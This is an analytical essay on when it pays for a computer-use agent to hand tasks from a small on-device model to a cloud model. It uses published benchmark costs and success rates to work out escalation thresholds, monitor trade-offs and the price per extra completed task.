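Escalation pays when the extra completed tasks are worth more than the cost of the cloud steps, checks and delays needed to complete them. The published results are detailed enough to estimate that value and cost in money, though with wide margins of error.

### The parts of the bill

The cost of one task is

cost = (device steps × a) + (cloud steps × b) + (checks × m) + (handovers × h)

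where a is the cost of a device step, b of a cloud step, m of one check by the monitor, and h of reading the history when another model takes over. Wasted steps have no term of their own. They add to the device steps, lengthen the history and may leave mistakes for the cloud model to undo.

Suppose the device model goes wrong at step 8 of a task, and a monitor that checks every four steps detects the error after step 12. The cloud model then finishes the task in ten steps, two of which undo earlier mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the step costs are close to those of EvoCUA-8B and Kimi K2.5 in Wei and colleagues' OSWorld test.

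| Part | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Device steps | 12 at $0.0007 | $0.008 |
| Checks | 3 at $0.002 | $0.006 |
| Reading the history | 18,000 tokens at $0.50 per million | $0.009 |
| Cloud steps | 10 at $0.006 | $0.060 |
| Total | | $0.083 |

Late detection accounts for about $0.019 of this, including $0.012 for the two clean-up steps. If the cloud model could have done the whole task in 16 steps, that would have cost $0.096, so starting on the device saved just over a cent.

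Checking less often saves on checks but wastes more steps. If a monitor checks every k steps and catches an existing failure with probability R each time, the average number of steps from the first mistake to the alarm is

(k + 1)/2 + k × (1 − R)/R

assuming that misses are independent. With R = 0.5, a monitor that checks every step reacts after 2 steps on average, and one that checks every four steps reacts after 6.5.

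A handover takes more computation the longer the task has run because, as Yuan and colleagues explain, only a model that keeps control can reuse its stored work on the earlier text. If each step adds 1,500 tokens, the cloud model must read 30,000 tokens for a single handover after step 20. For handovers after steps 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, it must read 90,000 in total, unless the cloud provider has kept its earlier work. A system that compares the models one step at a time will therefore tend to stay with the one already in use, even when the other would do better on the steps ahead.

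However, handovers don't always raise costs. Wei and colleagues report that a system combining EvoCUA and Kimi cost $0.051 per OSWorld task, less than the $0.071 or so expected from the cost of each model working alone. Seven of their eight combinations cost less than this kind of calculation predicts. One possible reason is that the cloud model receives the earlier steps as text, which is shorter than the screenshots it would have accumulated itself.

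A small model can handle many of the steps without greatly reducing cloud calls. In OpenPhone, Jiang and Huang found that the cloud model performed about 65% of the steps, but the system reduced cloud calls by only about 10%. If cloud steps were the only calls, the combined runs must have been almost 40% longer than cloud-only runs. But the count also includes extra model calls to monitor and coordinate the task, which probably offset part of the reduction.

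### The rule for one escalation

Let f be the chance that the device model will fail if it continues, r the chance that the cloud model would rescue such a failure, V the value of a completed task, and c the added cost of escalating. Without escalation, the expected value is (1 − f) × V. With escalation, it rises by f × r × V. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

f × r × V > c

The added cost c is the cost of finishing the task in the cloud minus the cost of the device steps this avoids. The rule has the same form as the one for a single StepGate action, but V is the value of the whole task.

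If a completed task saves a user two minutes, and the user values that time at $15 an hour, V is $0.50. Let r be 0.5 and c be $0.10. Escalation then pays if the chance of failure is above

0.10 / (0.5 × 0.50) = 40%

This threshold falls to 10% for a task worth $2. For the $0.50 task, it rises to 80% if the cloud model fixes only a quarter of failures.

With Vasudev and colleagues' allowance for successes that an intervention spoils, at rate d, the rule becomes

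(f × r − (1 − f) × d) × V > c

With d = 5%, the threshold for the $0.50 task rises from 40% to about 45%.

Deciding when to escalate requires estimating both the chance of failure, f, and the chance that the stronger model will fix the failure. In StepGate's tests, Younesi found that this rescue rate varied sharply with the type of error, such as a missing argument or a wrong value. Escalation can therefore be worthwhile for one action but not for another with the same chance of failure.

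The published averages give rough estimates of these terms. Kimi took part in 48.2% of EvoCUA's OSWorld tasks, and overall success rose by 14.9 percentage points, or about 0.31 extra successes per escalated task. Each escalated task cost about $0.06 more, so escalation paid on average if a completed task was worth more than about $0.19.

### False alarms and missed failures

A false alarm costs c, because the system pays for help it didn't need. A missed failure costs r × V − c, which is the expected value of the rescue minus its price. The threshold depends on the balance between the two:

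threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed failure)

For the $0.50 task, a false alarm costs $0.10 and a missed failure costs $0.15, so the break-even probability of failure is again 40%. For the $2 task, a missed failure costs $0.90, so the system should escalate on much weaker evidence.

The table applies this to 100 tasks, 40 of which the device model would fail. Each escalation costs $0.10, and the cloud model succeeds on half of the escalated tasks that the device model would fail.

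| Monitor | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Net gain if V = $0.50 | Net gain if V = $2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80% | 10% | $4.20 | $28.20 |
| Oversensitive | 80% | 40% | $2.40 | $26.40 |
| Cautious | 50% | 5% | $2.70 | $17.70 |
| None, escalates every task | 100% | 100% | $0.00 | $30.00 |

For the less valuable tasks, the cautious monitor beats the oversensitive one, even though it misses half of the failures. For the more valuable tasks, the cautious monitor comes last, and escalating everything beats even the accurate monitor. If the cloud model also failed 5% of the tasks that the device model would have completed, the accurate monitor would again be best, at $27.60 compared with $24.00 for escalating everything. The best monitor therefore depends on the value of the tasks as well as on its precision and recall.

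### The systems on one scale

The recovered gap measures how far a combined system moves from the device model's success rate towards the cloud model's:

recovered gap = (combined − device) / (cloud − device)

On AndroidLab, OpenPhone's device model completed 15.2% of the tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 56.5%, and the two together completed 47.1%. The recovered gap is therefore (47.1 − 15.2) / (56.5 − 15.2), or about 77%. The next table gives the same measure for other systems, along with the result of random switching where the researchers tested it.

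| System and test | Gap between the models | Cloud share | Recovered gap | Random switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPhone with Gemini 2.5 Pro, AndroidLab | 41.3 points | about 65% | 77% | not tested |
| StepWise, EvoCUA with Kimi K2.5, OSWorld | 16.8 points | 40.5% | 89% | not tested |
| StepWise, EvoCUA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, OSWorld | 14.8 points | 39.4% | 82% | not tested |
| StepWise, AgentTrek with GPT-5.2, WebArena | 29.8 points | 56.3% | 96% | not tested |
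| MAI-UI, AndroidWorld | 24.2 points | 57.3% | 68% | 36% |
| StepGate, tool calls | 34.0 points | 30% | 62% | 35% |
| Hera, ALFWorld | 42.3 points | not reported | 89% | 72% |
| Hera, WebShop | 31.8 points | not reported | 95% | 75% |
| Hera, AppWorld | 22.0 points | not reported | 87% | 22% |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues report Hera's cloud share only as an average over the three benchmarks, which is 46.3%. Their random baseline sent half of the steps to the cloud.

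Giving a random 65% of tasks to the cloud model from the start would recover about 65% of the gap. OpenPhone recovers 77%, which is 12 percentage points more, or about seven AndroidLab tasks.

The table still can't be read as a ranking, because tapping through a phone app, calling a calendar tool and cooling a wine bottle in a text game differ in how easily an agent can recover from a mistake. The results also depend on which models are paired. EvoCUA recovered 89% of the gap when paired with Kimi K2.5, but only about 53% when Wang, Oh and colleagues used the same monitor to pair it with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.

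Chance also has a larger effect on the recovered gap when the device and cloud models' success rates are close. In EvoCUA's test with Kimi, a 5-point change in the combined system's success rate would move the recovered gap by 30 percentage points. The recovered gap can even exceed 100%. In Jiang and Huang's extra test of 25 tasks on Chrome, TikTok, Reddit and Gmail, the device model completed 20%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 56% and the two together 64%. That is a recovered gap of 122%, although the combined system completed only two more tasks than Gemini.

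The cloud shares aren't fully comparable either. OpenPhone's share comes from a separate sample of tasks and several cloud models, while its success rate comes from a run with Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenPhone may also have had an advantage on AndroidLab, because its instructions list the device model's past success rates in some of the benchmark's apps. It would have no such record for most apps on a new user's phone.

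A system can recover most of the gap and still be unreliable. Hera recovered 95% of the gap on WebShop but completed only 34.1% of the tasks, because the cloud model completed just 35.6%.

### The price of one more completed task

Adding escalation to EvoCUA with Kimi raised the cost of 100 OSWorld tasks by $2.90 and completed 14.9 more of them, or about $0.19 for each additional success. Using Kimi for every step would cost another $8.10 and complete only 1.9 more, or about $4.30 each. The same calculation for all four OSWorld combinations in Wei and colleagues' results gives these prices per additional completed task:

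| Device and cloud model | Adding escalation | Then using the cloud for every step |
|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA with Kimi K2.5 | $0.19 | $4.30 |
| Qwen3-VL with Kimi K2.5 | $0.21 | $6.80 |
| EvoCUA with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.67 | $24.30 |
| Qwen3-VL with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $1.72 | $12.10 |

The second price is so much higher because the cloud model mostly takes over steps that the device model could have done. For a user who values a completed task at $0.50, EvoCUA with Kimi is worth paying for, but Kimi alone isn't worth the extra cost. For a user who values it at $10, Kimi alone is the better choice.

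The first column is more reliable than the second. The 1.9-point difference between the combined system and Kimi alone is about seven tasks, so much of it could easily be due to chance. If the true difference were 5 points, the second price would be about $1.60 instead of $4.30.

Hera shows the same pattern at lower prices, though the pattern is weaker where the device model is weakest. On ALFWorld, Zhang, Hu and colleagues' figures imply that each success Hera added cost about $0.01 in cloud fees, while each further success gained by using the cloud model alone cost about $0.16. On AppWorld, where the device model almost never succeeds without help, the corresponding figures are about $0.16 and $0.43.

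### Choosing the cloud model

Kimi K2.5 alone completed more of the OSWorld tasks than the combined system of EvoCUA and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (60.1% versus 55.4%) and cost less per task ($0.132 versus $0.224).

In Wei and colleagues' tests of EvoCUA with Kimi, the choice of cloud model affected cost more than the monitors did. Replacing the two monitors with checks at fixed intervals lowered success by about 3 points and added about $0.02 per task. Replacing Kimi with Claude lowered success by a similar amount but more than quadrupled the cost.

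The results on WebArena are less one-sided. GPT-5 mini alone completed 55.0% of the tasks at $0.053 per task, while gpt-oss-20b with GPT-5.2 completed 57.8% at $0.211 per task. Each additional success with the combined system therefore cost about $5.60.

Using Kimi alone sends every screen to the cloud, and it was slower. Assuming one request per step, Kimi alone needed about 186 seconds of model time per OSWorld task, compared with 107 for EvoCUA with Claude and 113 for EvoCUA with Kimi. These times come from data-centre hardware, and the EvoCUA pairings would probably lose their speed advantage on a phone. Despite the drawbacks of using Kimi alone, a developer should compare cloud models on the intended tasks before spending much effort on a better monitor.

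### Newer models and prices

Wei and colleagues used prices from March 2026, and the trade-off changes as prices fall. If Kimi's price halved and nothing else changed, adding escalation to EvoCUA would cost about $0.06 per extra success, and moving from there to using Kimi for every step would cost about $1.85 per extra success. A cheaper cloud model therefore justifies escalating more often, and it justifies dropping the device model entirely for more users.

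Stronger cloud models have a similar effect. Wang, Oh and colleagues' figures imply that Claude Opus 5 alone completed 72.9% of OSWorld tasks at roughly $0.50 per task. In the earlier test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 58.1% at $0.881 per task. The two tests used different sets of tasks, but the newer model appears better and cheaper.

With Opus 5, selective escalation also lost most of its price advantage. Adding StepWise's monitor to EvoCUA cost about $1.60 per extra success, and going from there to Opus 5 for every step cost about $1.50 per further success. Random escalation would also produce two roughly equal prices. LEASH did better, at about $1.40 and then over $2, but its advantage was still far smaller than the one EvoCUA had with Kimi.

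Local models have improved too, especially those that need a powerful laptop. In July 2026, *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* gave these results on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark:

| Model | Parameters | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 32 billion | 56.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 73.1% |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not published | 83.4% |

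Qwen-UI-Agent's parameters would take up about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits each, which a well-equipped laptop can hold. Escalating from it to Kimi K2.6 would usually mean moving to a weaker model. Claude Opus 4.8 was only 3.9 points better, so escalating to it would help little unless the two models failed on different tasks. The gap was wider on the longer tasks of OSWorld-v2, where Qwen-UI-Agent fully completed 13.9% and Opus 4.8 completed 20.6%.

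A cloud model can still complete many more tasks than a phone-sized one. The same report tested two 4-billion-parameter agents on tasks in real Android apps. PhoneBuddy-4B completed 53.5% of the tasks on MobileWorld-Real and 69.0% on AndroidDaily, while GELab-Zero-4B completed 31.3% and 73.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 86.2% and 93.8%.

Scores like these can overstate what a model achieves when it runs on the phone's own chip. In November 2026, Dong, Jiang and colleagues ran several compressed models on a Xiaomi 17 phone and tested them on AndroidWorld:

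| Model or system | Easy tasks | Medium and hard tasks | Time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-UI-2B | 8.2% | 0% | 13.3 s |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-4B | 16.3% | 3.6% | 18.6 s |
| DroidPrefill with Qwen3-4B | 37.7% | 7.3% | 5.2 s |

MAI-UI-2B completed about 5 of 116 tasks in this test, whereas its developers had reported 57. One likely reason is that the researchers shrank each screenshot to 512 × 512 pixels, which removed details the models needed to tap accurately. They did this because encoding a screenshot at or near full resolution took more than 80 seconds on the phone. Compressing the models may also have lowered their scores. The researchers' own system, DroidPrefill, avoids the image problem by reading a text description of the screen and choosing from a list of possible actions.

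At these success rates, trying the device model first may not be worth the wait. If it completes 10% of tasks, it can save at most 10% of the cloud bill, or about 1.3 cents per task at Kimi's OSWorld price. But the user has to wait through many failed attempts, and ten wasted steps with GUI-Owl-1.5-4B take about three minutes. DroidPrefill is a more plausible starting point for easy tasks. Harder tasks should start in the cloud unless privacy or lack of a connection rules that out.

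Buying hardware for local models is a separate decision. In *The AI Overkill Era*, Siegler (2026) argues that rising AI bills will push companies to mix local and cloud models. He compares the price of a capable computer, a few thousand dollars, with much larger cloud bills per employee. At the OSWorld prices, EvoCUA with Kimi saves about $0.08 per task compared with Kimi alone, so a $3,000 computer would pay for itself after about 37,000 tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the cloud model, it would take about 4,600 tasks. Someone who already owns the computer saves from the first task.

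### Costs missing from the figures

The dollar figures leave out several things that matter to users. Younesi writes the full objective as minimising the expected value of

task loss + λ₁C + λ₂D + λ₃E + λ₄P

where C is cloud use, D is delay, E is the energy used on the device and P is the amount of private context sent away. The weights λ put them all on one scale. They are hard to choose, and StepGate's experiments fix the cloud share at about 30% instead.

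The electricity to run a small model locally costs little. On Younesi's graphics processor, a typical call used 24 joules with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 144 joules with a 3-billion-parameter one. Twenty calls to the larger model would use about 0.8 watt-hours, which costs well under a tenth of a cent. The energy per call will differ on a phone, where heat and battery life can limit use and matter more than the electricity bill. The OSWorld costs instead assume an online provider's prices for EvoCUA's steps. If those steps were free, adding Kimi would cost about $0.27 per extra success instead of $0.19.

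Network outages are a reason to keep a device model. Suppose 10% of tasks begin without a connection and the device model can still attempt them. At the OSWorld success rates, EvoCUA with Kimi would complete about 56.7% of all tasks, while Kimi alone would complete 54.1%. The combined system completes more tasks than Kimi alone once more than about 4% of tasks are offline. This assumes that the tasks don't need the internet. An outage halfway through a takeover is harder to handle, because the device model has to read the cloud model's work before it can continue.

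Some failures aren't worth escalating because the cloud model fails too. Kimi failed about 40% of the OSWorld tasks, and Hera's cloud model failed more than three-quarters of the AppWorld tasks. A monitor that correctly detects the small model's failures on such tasks still escalates them, so the user pays for a cloud attempt that also fails. The rule avoids this only if the system can estimate r. A developer could train a second classifier on past escalations, or at least record which apps and kinds of task the cloud model rarely completes after escalation.

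Irreversible damage changes the calculation because no later rescue can repair it. Let H be the cost of the damage, and let g₁ and g₂ be the chances that the device model and the cloud model cause it. The rule then becomes

f × r × V + (g₁ − g₂) × H > c

Suppose a wrong payment would cost $50 and the device model has a 1% chance of making one. If the cloud model never made this mistake, escalation would prevent an expected loss of $0.50, which justifies a $0.10 call even when the task otherwise seems to be going well. If both models are equally likely to make the mistake, escalation gives no protection, and it is better to ask the user. *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* includes asking the user among the agent's actions, so that the agent can get explicit confirmation before payments and other consequential steps.
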